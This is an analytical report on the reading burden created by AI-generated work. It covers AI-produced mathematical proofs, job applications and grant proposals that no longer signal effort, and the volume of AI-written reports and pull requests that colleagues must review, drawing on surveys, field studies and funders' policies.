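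*How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, by seven Lean specialists (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026), warns that a badly run effort to put all of mathematics into Lean would probably do lasting damage. The Axiom case suggests this could happen if later proofs came to depend on thousands of definitions that nobody has read.

Sometimes the code covers less than the paper does. Xena counts 290 of OpenAI's theorems with Lean code, but for about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not said otherwise, but a reader has to open the code to find out. By 12 November nobody had systematically compared the statements in the code with those in the papers, although Xena's author saw no reason to expect mismatches.

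A Lean certificate doesn't tell a reader why a theorem is true. OpenAI's model produced a proof, with a Lean certificate, of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for many years, tried to read the paper. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reproduces her text messages, in which she calls it "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help". The paper cited earlier work without explaining why known impossibility results did not rule out using it, and many citations were irrelevant. She asked Astra, another OpenAI model, what a central part of the proof was supposed to achieve, and it pieced the answer together from claims scattered throughout the paper.

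People also have to connect the new proofs with earlier work. Roman Sauer, one of the mathematicians in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), recognised one of his favourite tricks in the solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". The trick is to replace one kind of geometric object with another. Someone who had never used it would probably have taken much longer to notice the connection.

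Finally, they have to judge which results matter. Leech and colleagues report that the model solved 90 of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics, but AI models compiled the ranking. Xiaolei Wu, another contributor to *Proofs and Prompts*, found almost all the major open problems in group theory on OpenAI's list, while people in other fields still insisted that the problems solved in theirs were not so important.

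### How long the reading takes

Nobody assigned the papers to readers. Mathematicians went first to the problems they had worked on themselves, which is efficient because those problems require the least background reading. But this leaves the work of checking to the few people who know each problem best.

Henry Wilton, who also contributed to *Proofs and Prompts*, cared about at least 13 of the problems and expected to need months to check and digest their proofs. After a glance at the write-ups, he thought they varied "wildly in quality". theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes Melissa Lee of Monash University as saying that a senior colleague found one paper so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it "straight into the bin". Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), a summary of a report in The Verge, includes an estimate that mathematicians will need years to make sense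 of the whole release.

A specialist might need two weeks, or 80 hours, to understand one result. That is a guess, but it fits Wilton's estimate, because 13 results would then take six months. At $60 an hour, understanding a result would cost $4,800, about 5 to 48 times as much as producing it. Understanding all 372 would take one person about 15 years. Lean might remove much of the time spent looking for errors, but it would help little in a case like Moshkovitz's, where the paper already had a certificate.

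Mathematicians who publish an important proof usually do much of the explaining themselves, by giving talks and answering colleagues' questions. OpenAI's manuscripts had no named authors to do this, and on 7 October Aaronson thought that hardly any human understood any of the proofs.

### What mathematicians asked of OpenAI

OpenAI approached several prominent mathematicians about forming an advisory board, but they set up an independent one instead, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). Its nine members, who include Timothy Gowers and Edward Witten, are unpaid. They surveyed mathematicians, received more than 600 replies, and published their recommendations in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) a week before OpenAI released the manuscripts.

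| What AGMAI asked AI companies to do | What OpenAI did in October |
|---|---|
| Search the literature and credit earlier ideas | Promised better citations in future releases |
| Rewrite each proof as a readable paper | Promised better explanations in future releases |
| Use a repository that no AI company controls | Used its own GitHub repository and said it was exploring alternatives |
| Publish the prompts, a summary of the reasoning, and the cost | Gave prompts and summaries for ten results, and an average computing cost |
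| Put proofs into Lean as far as possible | Supplied Lean code with about 45% of the manuscripts and promised more |
| Say how many problems the model failed to solve and how the company chose them | Gave the number attempted |
| Pay for work on understanding the results | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |

OpenAI postponed improving the citations and explanations, the two changes that would have saved readers the most time. AGMAI had pointed out that AI models make such improvements easy, and wanted the companies to make them before publication. The explanation Astra gave Moshkovitz supports AGMAI's point. OpenAI could have asked a model for the same explanation once and put it in the paper, instead of leaving every reader to ask separately.

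The number of failures also helps readers judge how far to trust an unchecked proof. The day after the release, Marcus (2026) complained in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* that "we know nothing about the failure rate", and Wilton made a similar complaint. The figure of 4,000 attempts partly answers them. But readers aren't harmed by a problem on which the model makes no progress, and they can't tell from this figure how many of the published proofs are wrong.

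AGMAI also wanted the money for human understanding to go through existing non-profit institutions, so that neither the companies nor AGMAI would choose which work to support. This would prevent a company from paying only for attention to the results that make it look best. The recommendations describe "substantial negative externalities" from using mathematical results as marketing.

### An unrequested release

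The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM, 2026) objected that "mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done". It called releasing over 700 files at once a demonstration of power and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI.

AHM also accused OpenAI of ignoring AGMAI, which had asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use. OpenAI did ignore that request, but AGMAI also wanted companies that already had significant results to release them as soon as possible, so keeping the manuscripts secret would have gone against its advice too.

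Aaronson answers that anyone may try to solve an open problem, "even a hated corporation", and that no one could enforce a rule against it once ordinary subscribers have models this good. He is right that the lack of requests for the manuscripts is a poor objection by itself, because mathematicians rarely ask for each other's papers either, and nobody has to read OpenAI's. If OpenAI had sent all 722 manuscripts to journals, as Wilton thinks it should have, many more volunteers would have felt obliged to review them.

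Someone working on one of the 372 problems can't easily ignore the release, though. If the solution has a Lean proof of the right statement, that person at least knows the problem is settled. Solutions without such a proof burden these people most, because a doctoral student whose thesis depends on the problem can't safely continue or give up until somebody has checked the paper.

The results still only have to save as much time as people spend on them. If each result takes two weeks to read, that means saving the field an average of two weeks' work on each problem. Mathematicians had already spent far longer than that on many of the problems. The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) quotes one mathematician who said a human with the same achievement would win "an instant Fields Medal", the field's best-known prize. Aaronson knows of no direct practical use for the results,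 but expects that people who understood the ideas could do many new things with them. Once somebody has written a clear explanation, later readers will need much less than two weeks.

The benefits are therefore likely to far outweigh the effort of reading. Wilton's main complaint is about the loss of open problems, which he describes as a resource that mathematicians built up over decades or centuries, and that gives them long-term goals and a way to measure progress. Clearer papers and more Lean code would not make up for that loss. Henry Bradford, in the same collection, worries that bright young people will no longer have enough reason to spend years learning the craft.

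### Authors who simplify the proof first

The requests in the table concern proofs that nobody understands yet. AGMAI recommends that a mathematician who fully understands a result and takes responsibility for it follow the usual routine of posting a preprint, submitting it to a journal and giving talks. So when an AI model has written the proof, somebody has to understand it before publication.

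Authors who also simplify a proof do once what each reader would otherwise have to do separately. If simplifying it takes the authors 200 hours and saves each of 50 readers 20 hours, it saves readers 1,000 hours in total. Readers can also ask the authors questions, and the authors can take responsibility for the answers.

This work is more worthwhile for people who already study the problem, because they can digest its solution faster than others and would want to understand it anyway. If they do it before publication, they can also receive credit as authors. Moshkovitz had a strong interest in the Unique Games Conjecture, but she started reading after OpenAI had published the proof, and anyone who writes a clear version now will be explaining a result that is already public.

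Authorship can reward people for digesting a proof only if the result is important enough for them to want their name on it. Many of the smaller results are not, though if nobody finds them interesting they take up little attention. Authors must also say what the AI did, or they will get credit for finding ideas they only explained.

An AI company can also pay people to do this work. For ten results that OpenAI released in August, people prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then translated the proofs into Lean. thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes OpenAI's estimate that finding the ten solutions would cost about $2,000 in computing at its normal prices. That would pay for 33 hours of a person's time at $60 an hour, so the human work on the manuscripts probably cost more than the computing used to find the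 solutions.

Mathematics departments could reward such work even when it doesn't lead to authorship. After 32 mathematicians met at Harvard in late October, Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommended crediting people for taking part in large collaborations and recognising more kinds of scholarly work in hiring and promotion. The participants acknowledge that these changes may temporarily add to faculty's work, since contributions of this kind are harder to compare than lists of theorems.

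## Job applications and grant proposals: when a good text no longer shows effort

Employers read a job application partly to find out how much the applicant understands and cares about the job, much as code reviewers used to look for signs of effort. An application therefore loses some of its value if an AI model wrote it, while a mathematical proof would be just as valid. When AI writes the applications, employers also have more to read and learn less from it.

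### What a tailored letter used to show

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) set out the theory of costly signals, using education as the example. If studying is easier for able people, employers can treat a degree as evidence of ability, even if the course taught nothing relevant.

A letter tailored to a particular job can work the same way. Suppose ten people apply for a job and two of them are capable. The job is worth $40 to each applicant. Capable applicants quickly see what the job involves, so writing a tailored letter takes them only $5 worth of time, while it takes the others $15 worth. The employer picks at random from those who send a tailored letter.

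- If only the two able applicants write tailored letters, each has a one-in-two chance of the job, worth $20. That is more than $5, so they write.
- If one of the others also wrote a tailored letter, that person would have a one-in-three chance, worth $13.33. That is less than $15, so they don't write.

The employer can therefore tell who is able, although anyone could have written such a letter.

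If AI lowers the cost to ten cents for everybody, all ten applicants send tailored letters, because a one-in-ten chance is still worth $4. The employer then learns nothing from the letters. The same happens if AI cuts everyone's cost by 80%, to $1 and $3. The less able applicants still pay three times as much, but $3 is too little to deter them.

This leaves the employer with two losses. If an able worker is worth $200 to the employer and any other worker $50, picking at random yields $80 on average instead of $200, a loss of $120. If the number of applicants also doubles, and each letter takes two minutes to read at $60 an hour, the cost of reading rises from $20 to $40. The employer could have AI read the letters and save most of the $40. But this wouldn't recover the $120, because the letters no longer show which applicants are able.

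### Tailored proposals on Freelancer.com

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) measured this change on Freelancer.com, a website where employers post short jobs and workers reply with a price and a written proposal. They studied about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, posted between January 2021 and July 2024, and the 2.7 million applications for them. They compared applications from before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. In April 2023, the site added its own AI tool that writes a proposal in one click.

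To measure tailoring, Galdin and Silbert had an AI model score each proposal 0, 1 or 2 on nine questions. Five questions were about the particular job, such as whether the worker had read its details and understood its goal. The other four were about general qualities, such as relevant experience and clear English. The first five counted double, but a proposal scored zero on them if it was almost identical to another one from the same worker. They then scaled the total to run from 0 to 18. In a small check, the model disagreed with human readers no more than the readers disagreed with each other.

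| Average | Before ChatGPT | After |
|---|---|---|
| Applications per job | 29 | 63 |
| Applications the employer probably considered | 12 | 17 |
| Tailoring score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Minutes spent on an application | 1.47 | 1.08 |
| Price cut that helps as much as better tailoring | $25.67 | $14.85 |

The last three figures in the right-hand column are for jobs posted from late March 2024. In the last row, "better tailoring" means a score one standard deviation higher, which is a typical distance from the average. Before ChatGPT, a proposal with better tailoring improved a worker's chances as much as asking for $25.67 less. By 2024, the equivalent reduction had fallen to $14.85.

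Before ChatGPT, employers had good reason to care about tailoring. Workers who spent longer on a proposal tailored it more and, if hired, more often finished the job with a five-star rating. In the later data, the tailoring score no longer predicted the rating. Time spent still did, but employers can't see it. Among proposals written with the site's own tool, the most tailored ones took the least time. The scores also varied more than before, so employers' loss of interest in tailoring can't be explained by all the proposals looking the same.

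Each application took less time to write, but applicants as a group probably spent more time. Multiplying the averages gives a total of about 43 minutes of writing per job before ChatGPT and 68 afterwards, though at most one applicant could get each job.

### Who gets hired when proposals say nothing

Galdin and Silbert also simulated a market in which proposals convey no information. Using the data from before ChatGPT, they inferred each worker's ability and costs from the worker's asking price and the time spent on the proposal. They then removed the proposals, so that employers could see only prices and details such as reputation and country.

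In the simulation, employers hired workers from the top fifth by ability 19% less often, and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. The drop was largest, at 24%, for able workers with high costs, because they couldn't lower their prices enough to compete. Workers' profiles were a poor substitute for proposals, since the visible details explained only about 3% of the differences in ability.

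The average winning price fell by 5%. Employers got worse workers but paid them less, and gained less than 1% overall. Workers as a group lost 4%, even though they no longer spent time on proposals. In the earlier example, the employer bore the loss because the price was fixed, but on Freelancer.com most of the loss falls on able workers.

These results depend on several strong assumptions:

- Proposals are worthless as evidence. Employers still responded to tailoring in 2024, so the simulation probably overstates the change up to then.
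- AI changes nothing else. Workers are no more productive, the number of applicants stays the same, and reading costs employers nothing.
- Employers don't introduce tests or other checks, and they don't treat a high price as a sign of quality.
- Effort costs able workers less. "Ability" in the model is whatever makes a worker willing to spend an extra minute on a proposal.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, measured what happened on the same site when it introduced its AI tool, using 5.8 million applications from January to September 2023. The correlation between tailoring and callbacks, in which an employer contacts an applicant, fell by 52%, and by more among experienced employers. Employers relied more on workers' reputation scores, whose correlation with callbacks rose by 22%.

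But Cui and colleagues found no change in hiring rates, completed jobs or wages, so the 5% fall in prices remains a prediction. Five months may have been too short for prices to adjust.

Relying on reputation is hard on newcomers. In Galdin and Silbert's data, the share of applications from people who had never been hired on the site rose from 13% to 21%. Employers were therefore giving more attention to work histories while more applicants had none.

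### How much worse do employers choose?

Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, tested this with people whose expertise they knew. In 2023, 343 people wrote pitches for a job or a start-up, both in a field they had worked in and in one they hadn't. They first wrote each pitch without ChatGPT and could then use it to improve the text. About 800 people with hiring or investing experience then judged how likely each writer was to be an expert, knowing which pitches involved ChatGPT.

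The evaluators made 4% to 9% larger errors when writers could use ChatGPT. This effect is modest, and when measured by average squared error, it was too small to distinguish from chance. The evaluators rated the ChatGPT pitches higher but did not think that more of the writers were experts. They were willing to pay an average of $39.37 for better evidence, such as a background check, when judging the ChatGPT pitches, compared with $37.27 for the other pitches.

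*Labor market signals* (Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues, 2026) reports two field experiments on cover letters. AI improved the weakest letters most, but this didn't lead to more interviews, because the improvements were mainly in standard passages that matter little to recruiters. Recruiters who learned about the AI use placed more value on good letters that people had written themselves. This helps those applicants only if recruiters can recognise such letters.

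Applications are also increasing outside Freelancer.com. Cui and colleagues cite a 2025 report that applications on the networking site LinkedIn rose 45% in a year, an increase many people attribute to AI.

Employers can limit their reading by stopping early. On Freelancer.com they went from considering about 12 of 29 applications per job to about 17 of 63, so an applicant's chance of being considered fell from roughly 41% to 27%. This shifted much of the burden of the extra applications onto applicants. Strong applicants lose out because employers are less likely to read their applications and less likely to notice how good they are.

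### Six applications a year at NIH

Grant reviewers can't stop reading when they have seen enough, because funders promise to assess every eligible proposal. Since September 2025, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which fund medical research, have limited each principal investigator (the researcher who leads a project) to six applications per calendar year. The limit includes revised and resubmitted applications, but not those for training and conference grants.

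NIH (2025) said that AI tools had enabled investigators to submit more than 40 different applications in a single round. Assuming, as a guess, that three reviewers spend four hours each on an application, reviewing 40 applications takes 480 hours, or 12 working weeks, while reviewing six takes less than two weeks.

NIH doesn't say in the notice how many investigators did this, and it expects the limit to affect only a "relatively small number" of people. It does not appear to have published any results. The limit can't have reduced reviewers' work by much unless those few people were sending a large share of all applications.

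The yearly limit on applications can also hurt investigators who don't use AI. Someone who submits three proposals, has them rejected and resubmits a revised version of each has reached the limit. A jointly led application counts towards the limit of every leader, which gives researchers a reason to avoid leading projects together.

However, a limit on the number of proposals can restore some of the information that reviewers lose when proposals take little effort to write. If the limit is six, an investigator with ten ideas has to leave out four, so reviewers know that the investigator preferred the six they see.

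NIH also does not consider applications "substantially developed by AI" to be the applicant's own ideas. If it detects AI use after awarding a grant, it can refuse to cover costs or end the grant. This rule is harder to defend than the limit, because an AI-written description of a researcher's own idea takes no longer to review than one the researcher wrote.

### Why one proposal per person wasn't enough in Europe

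The European Research Council (ERC) has a much stricter limit. University of South Bohemia's *The ERC has published the 2027 work programme* explains that an applicant may normally submit only one proposal under each year's programme. Researchers whose proposals do badly in the first stage of assessment are also barred from later calls. A grade of B in 2026, or a C in 2025 or 2026, rules them out for 2027. Unlike a submission fee, this penalty does not affect successful applicants.

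Applications still rose by 60%, from 4,807 to 7,710, in the 2027 call for Starting Grants, which give early-career researchers about €1.5 million over five years. As with papers and pull requests, a limit per person doesn't help when more people apply.

AI is only one possible reason for the rise in applications. Research POP's *ERC Starting Grant Applications Rise by 60%* (2026) notes that the ERC had just widened eligibility from two to seven years after the PhD to anyone within ten years of it. That doubles the number of eligible years, which could explain the whole increase.

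But demand was already growing under the old rule. ERC's *Starting Grants 2026 applications* (2025) reports that applications rose by 13% and 22.4% in the two previous calls. Applications for Advanced Grants, which are for established researchers, rose by 37% between 2024 and 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU research grant applications surge 60% amid €594m funding limit* (2026). In Daily Baltic's *ERC starter grant success rate set to fall below 5%* (2026), the ERC's president, Maria Leptin, says that language models help applicants write and format proposals much faster. AI has probably contributed to the growth, but these figures can't show how much.

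The expected success rate fell from 8.8% to 4.8%. Daily Baltic reports that a budget cut reduced the number of grants from 421 to 373. If the number of applications had stayed the same, 373 grants would have meant a success rate of 7.8%, so the extra applications account for about three percentage points of the four-point drop. The ERC now has to assess about 21 proposals for each grant, compared with 11 the year before.

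Proposals may also be getting harder to tell apart. *ШІ ДОПОМАГАЄ ГОТУВАТИ ГРАНТОВІ ЗАЯВКИ, АЛЕ ЗВУЖУЄ РОЗМАЇТТЯ НАУКОВИХ ІДЕЙ* (Коваленко, 2026) is a Ukrainian summary of a study of about 6,000 applications to two American funders, NIH and the National Science Foundation. The study found that the more of an application AI had written, the more closely it resembled projects that had already been funded. AI could be steering researchers towards conventional ideas, or only describing their ideas in conventional words.

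If reviewers can't choose between proposals by their text, they will probably give more weight to preliminary results and existing partnerships. *AI exposes what grant review really measures* (Trattner and LaRosa, 2026) compares two researchers to show who would lose from this. One wants to study AI news systems in a language with few speakers, where no dataset exists. The other studies a popular English-language system and already has results. A panel can reasonably call the second project more feasible, but if panels always decide this way, nobody will study the less common language properly. Freelancers can at least lower their prices when employers can't see how good they are, but a grant applicant can do little to make up for a lack of data.

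### Letting AI reject proposals

Some funders have tried to save reading time with AI. In September 2026, Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported that CRANE had used AI to reject half of the applications to a British cybersecurity call, funded with public money from UK Research and Innovation, before any person had read them. Ten days later, the same publication's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026) reported that CRANE would look again at all the applications after a backlash, so people had to do the work that AI was supposed to spare them.

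*Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Yusuf, 2026) tested six freely available models on 2,267 applications to two British research councils. The best model's rankings had a correlation of 0.26 with reviewers' average scores, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. If scores follow a bell curve, a funder that rejected the lower half of such a ranking would lose about 28% of the proposals that reviewers would have put in their top 5%. Stronger models might do better, and CRANE may have used a different kind of system.

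But the human reviewers hardly agreed with each other either. The average correlation between two of them was 0.24, compared with 0.19 between the model and a single reviewer. Yusuf suggests using AI to replace one reviewer or help find the weakest proposals. Members of the final panels agreed more closely, with a correlation of 0.38, and the model was much worse at predicting their scores.

### Whose time the alternatives take

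Employers and funders can look for evidence that is harder to produce with AI, or they can reduce the number of applications.

| Alternative | Applicant's time | Recipient's time | Who may lose out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | As long as the interview | At least as long | Able people who interview badly |
| Supervised test | Often hours | Setting and marking it | People with little free time |
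| Referral | Asking for one | Little, but it takes the referee's time | People without contacts |
| Work history | Years of earlier work | Very little | Newcomers |
| Lottery | Enough to qualify | Checking who qualifies | The strongest applicants |
| Cap | Choosing what to send | Reading what arrives | People with many good ideas |

An interview takes up both sides' time, so nobody can use an agent to apply for hundreds of jobs and then attend every interview. But an employer with 63 applicants can't interview them all and still needs a way to choose whom to interview. The employer could have an AI system conduct the interviews, but then applicants would spend hours on a process that takes the employer almost no time.

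A referral depends on a third person, who spends a little time and risks their reputation. Galdin and Silbert suggest short trial hires, which let employers judge the work itself. If the employer pays for the trial, the worker is at least compensated for their time.

Lotteries take the least time, and they make the most sense when reviewers can't tell good proposals apart. They also remove any reason to polish a proposal beyond what it needs to qualify. But they attract more applicants, so they need a cap on entries as well. If every eligible applicant had a 4.8% chance of €1.5 million, each entry would be worth €72,000 in research money on average.

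A cap on applications works only if people can't cheaply buy more. In 2023, free members of Freelancer.com could apply for six jobs a month. For $8.95, the Plus plan allowed 100 applications, about nine cents each, and included the AI tool to write them. The site earned money from the extra applications, and employers had to sort through them.

### People who write in a second language

Making good writing easier to produce also helps people whose weak language skills used to hide their other abilities. This is fairer, and it can also make applications more informative. In experiments by Cowgill and colleagues, evaluators judged writers from non-English-speaking countries more accurately when those writers could use ChatGPT. ChatGPT improved experts' pitches more than non-experts', probably because people need some knowledge of a field to tell it what to write and to notice its mistakes.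 Across all writers, though, evaluators were less accurate when writers could use ChatGPT.

Employers on Freelancer.com might also have lost little if AI had only corrected people's English. Before ChatGPT, they favoured applicants whose proposals fitted the job, while general qualities such as clear English made no measurable difference to whom they hired. The harm came from AI writing proposals that looked as if the applicant had given the job some attention.

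This hurts some able workers in poorer countries. Before ChatGPT, employers were willing to pay about $75 more for a worker from non-English-speaking Europe than for one from South Asia with the same reputation and an equally good proposal. A South Asian worker could make up about a third of that gap with a well-tailored proposal, but by 2024 such a proposal made up only about a fifth.

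## Reports and code sent to colleagues within one firm

A firm pays both the employee who writes a report and the colleagues who read it. A textbook remedy for an externality is to merge the parties, so that one owner bears the whole cost. If a shared budget were enough, AI output would waste much less time inside firms than among volunteer maintainers.

Colleagues have to keep working together, so someone who sends them useless work risks a bad reputation. A stranger can escape a bad reputation by opening a new account.

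### Who decides what to send

The firm pays for both the sender's time and the readers' time, but individual employees decide what to send. If an employee saves two hours by having AI write a report, and six colleagues each need an extra half hour to work out what it means, the firm loses an hour overall. The employee still gains two hours, and each colleague loses too little time to make a complaint worthwhile.

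Output is much easier to measure than the time colleagues spend reading it, so managers may not know when to ask for a clearer report. Some companies also measure how much AI their staff use. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) reports that Salesforce has set minimum monthly targets for spending on tokens, the units of text that AI providers bill for. In the paper's own data on 404 engineers at the software company JetBrains, a week with twice an engineer's usual token use had only about 10% more commits (saved sets of code changes). Neither token use nor the number of commits measures the time colleagues spent reading the results.

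*Why People Create AI "Workslop"* (Niederhoffer, Robichaux and Hancock, 2026) quotes an executive vice president who complained that "use of AI" was "prized more than quality and effectiveness". An employee under such pressure has a reason to send more AI-written work even if nobody needs it.

### The workslop survey

The word "workslop" comes from *AI-Generated “Workslop” Is Destroying Productivity* (Niederhoffer, Kellerman and colleagues, 2025) and means AI-generated work that looks good but lacks the substance to move a task forward. Gizmodo quotes the researchers as saying that workslop "transfers the effort from creator to receiver", which makes it an externality between colleagues.

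The researchers work at BetterUp, a company that sells coaching to employers, and at Stanford University's Social Media Lab. They surveyed 1,150 full-time American desk workers online in August and September 2025. Nolan (2025), in *Is AI-generated ‘workslop’ to blame for a lack of productivity gains?*, reports the main results:

- 40% had received workslop in the past month.
- Just under half of it passed between colleagues at the same level. Some also came from managers and from people who reported to the recipient.
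- Recipients spent just under two hours on each piece.
- Based on their salaries, this cost $186 a month per affected worker, or over $9 million a year for an organisation of 10,000 people.

The last figure assumes that about 41% of the 10,000 are affected, since $186 × 12 × 4,100 is about $9.1 million.

These findings rest on what respondents remembered and suspected. *Is there an AI workslop problem?* (Collins, 2025) reproduces the main survey question, which covered work that respondents believed came from AI and that was unhelpful, low in quality "and/or" seemed to lack effort. A useful document could therefore count as workslop if it seemed to lack effort. Collins also treats the two hours as a monthly total. That would value the average respondent's time at $93 an hour, so Nolan's reading of two hours per piece, with more than one piece a month, seems more likely.

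Collins mainly objects that the survey has nothing to compare these costs with. People sent each other bad work before AI, and those who now send workslop might have written something just as bad themselves. The survey also left out good AI-written work and the time it saved. He is right that the survey can't show whether AI makes firms less productive. But bad reports now take much less time to write, so AI could still increase their number.

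The researchers' later article reports that, in the same survey, 53% admitted sending colleagues at least some AI-generated work that was unhelpful, low-effort or low-quality. Most said they did so because they were overstretched. About half of respondents thought less of a colleague's ability or reliability after receiving such work, so senders' reputations do suffer, but evidently not enough to stop them.

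BetterUp has since extended the survey to nearly 2,300 workers in the United States, Canada and Britain. According to its web page *Workslop*, 44% of Canadian desk workers had received workslop in the past month and 55% had sent it. These results are similar to the earlier ones, which is reassuring, but they come from the same researchers, and BetterUp offers its own services as a remedy on the same page.

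A 2026 JetBrains survey of its own employees is a more independent check. Of the 299 who answered the question, 55% had handled material from colleagues that they suspected was AI-generated. They spent an average of 1.6 hours a week on it, or about $415 a month at $60 an hour. This is more than twice the workslop figure, but the question covered good material as well as bad, and JetBrains, which builds AI coding tools, probably uses AI more than most companies.

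The benefits also seem larger. Technical staff who rated their coding agents typically reported saving ten hours a week. Such estimates can be badly wrong. In a trial that Agarwal and colleagues cite, developers took 19% longer with AI but thought they had been faster. But the savings could be several times smaller than reported and still exceed 1.6 hours. The ten hours also left out time spent on colleagues' AI-generated material, because the question covered only the respondent's own tool.

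The burden also fell more heavily on team leads, 73% of whom had handled suspected AI material, compared with 50% of other staff. Team leads reported no greater benefit from AI than other staff did, so a firm can gain overall while its team leads lose time.

### A firm that doubled its pull requests

The evidence on code is stronger because it comes from records of what people did. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to double their productivity with AI within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. It draws on records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

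The company reached its target in the tenth month. Developers who were active in a given month opened an average of 21.2 pull requests in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The median request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61, so the increase in requests didn't come from splitting work into smaller pieces. AI probably explains only part of that increase. After allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month, He and colleagues estimate that using AI raised a developer's output by about half.

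The number of requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, partly because more people were contributing, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many requests to handle. By the end, people reviewed 68% of requests, down from 89%, and commented in writing on 21%, down from 39%. AI reviewed 84%, up from 19%.

Applying these percentages to the growth in volume gives a rough idea of how much people actually reviewed. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 in April 2026:

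| What people did with them | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| Did not review | 11 | 99 |

People commented on about two-thirds more requests than before, so they didn't review less in total. But their effort grew only slightly faster than the number of reviewers, and they approved most of the extra requests without comment or didn't review them at all.

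The requests that still received comments also took longer. Before the increase, one in ten took more than about 63 hours from first commit to completion. That threshold rose to 114 hours at the peak and was still around 73 in 2026. The company sped up its work overall by sending fewer requests through this queue.

The code did not obviously get worse. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These measures would show a sudden drop in quality but could fail to show rare failures, or code that becomes hard to maintain because nobody understands it.

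A firm that counted both costs might also have reduced human review. In April 2026, developers each used about $856 worth of one AI tool, or roughly $19 per pull request. Half an hour of a reviewer's time at $60 an hour costs $30. If AI can check a small change well enough, it makes sense to save the $30. But the company had made the number of merged pull requests its target, and that number rises whether a reviewer reads the code carefully or approves it unread. Managers therefore can't tell from it whether they are cutting unnecessary work or skipping reviews they need.

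The change at this one company may be less common elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that develop AI. People reviewed a smaller share of AI-written requests to change code than of other requests, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. A few people who submit a lot of AI-written code may therefore account for much of the gap.

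### More code than releases

Even when all the code is good, people still have to decide what to include, test it and release it. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) compares more than 100,000 GitHub developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. With all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, commits rose by 180%, the number of projects developers worked on by 50%, and releases by only 30%.

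The 180% rise in commits includes the effect of autonomous agents, which the 30% rise in releases leaves out. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers did not estimate these agents' effect on releases because the agents can't release software themselves. Without the agents, commits rose by 140%, still far more than releases.

Demirer and colleagues explain the gap with a model in which code and human effort are hard to substitute for each other. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean that extra code is useless without a matching increase in human effort. In a simplified version with one stage and equal weights, output is

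*Y* = (½*C*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3),

where *C* is the amount of code and *H* the human effort spent on it afterwards. Both start at 1, so *Y* is 1 as well. If *C* doubles and *H* stays the same, output rises by 21%. Even an unlimited amount of code would raise it by only 26%. Doubling *H* as well would double output, so once code is plentiful, a firm gains more from extra reviewing and testing than from extra code.

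The study doesn't measure reviewing time, and it excludes software that firms make only for their own use. Releases might also lag because developers are still deciding what users want. In four app marketplaces, more new apps appeared but people's total use of them did not increase, so some of the extra software may have had little value.

Faros AI, which sells tools for analysing developers' work, has reported larger changes among 22,000 developers. Between each organisation's periods of lowest and highest AI use, the median time that a pull request spent in review rose by 441.5%, and the number of requests merged without any review rose by 31.3%. These are the vendor's own measurements, and time in review can include waiting as well as reading. Treude and Baltes add that the figure for unreviewed merges comes from pull-request records, so it would rise if people discussed changes with an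 agent rather than in the pull request, even if they still reviewed every change.

### Showing effort and writing short summaries

One remedy is a rule of etiquette. *If You are Asking for Human Attention, Demonstrate Human Effort* describes a teammate who answered the author's design proposal with an AI-written critique and a note saying "I didn't read this, so it might not be entirely accurate". The author wondered why the critique was worth reading if it hadn't been worth the teammate's time. The author now labels AI text, adds personal comments to it and checks AI-written code before asking anyone to review it.

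This rule makes the sender do some of the screening, but it should require only effort that helps the reader. Rewriting an AI critique by hand would take the teammate an hour and save the author no time, while marking the two points that matter might take five minutes. Nobody appears to have tested whether the rule saves time overall.

A sender can save colleagues time by writing a short summary. If the summary takes ten minutes to write and saves each of eight readers five minutes, the firm gains half an hour. Treude and Baltes plan an experiment in which developers review AI-generated changes with a short explanation, the original prompt, the full record of the agent's session, or only the code. They will measure reviewing time and the defects reviewers find. Measuring defects matters because a convincing summary could also lead reviewers to miss mistakes.

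Labels are easier to introduce but probably save less time. The company that He and colleagues studied already labelled AI-written pull requests, and by the end about 90% of all pull requests had the label. A label on almost everything doesn't help a reviewer decide what to read first. A label that showed whether the sender had read and tested the code would be more useful, if people filled it in honestly.

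### Training, AI review and measuring readers' time

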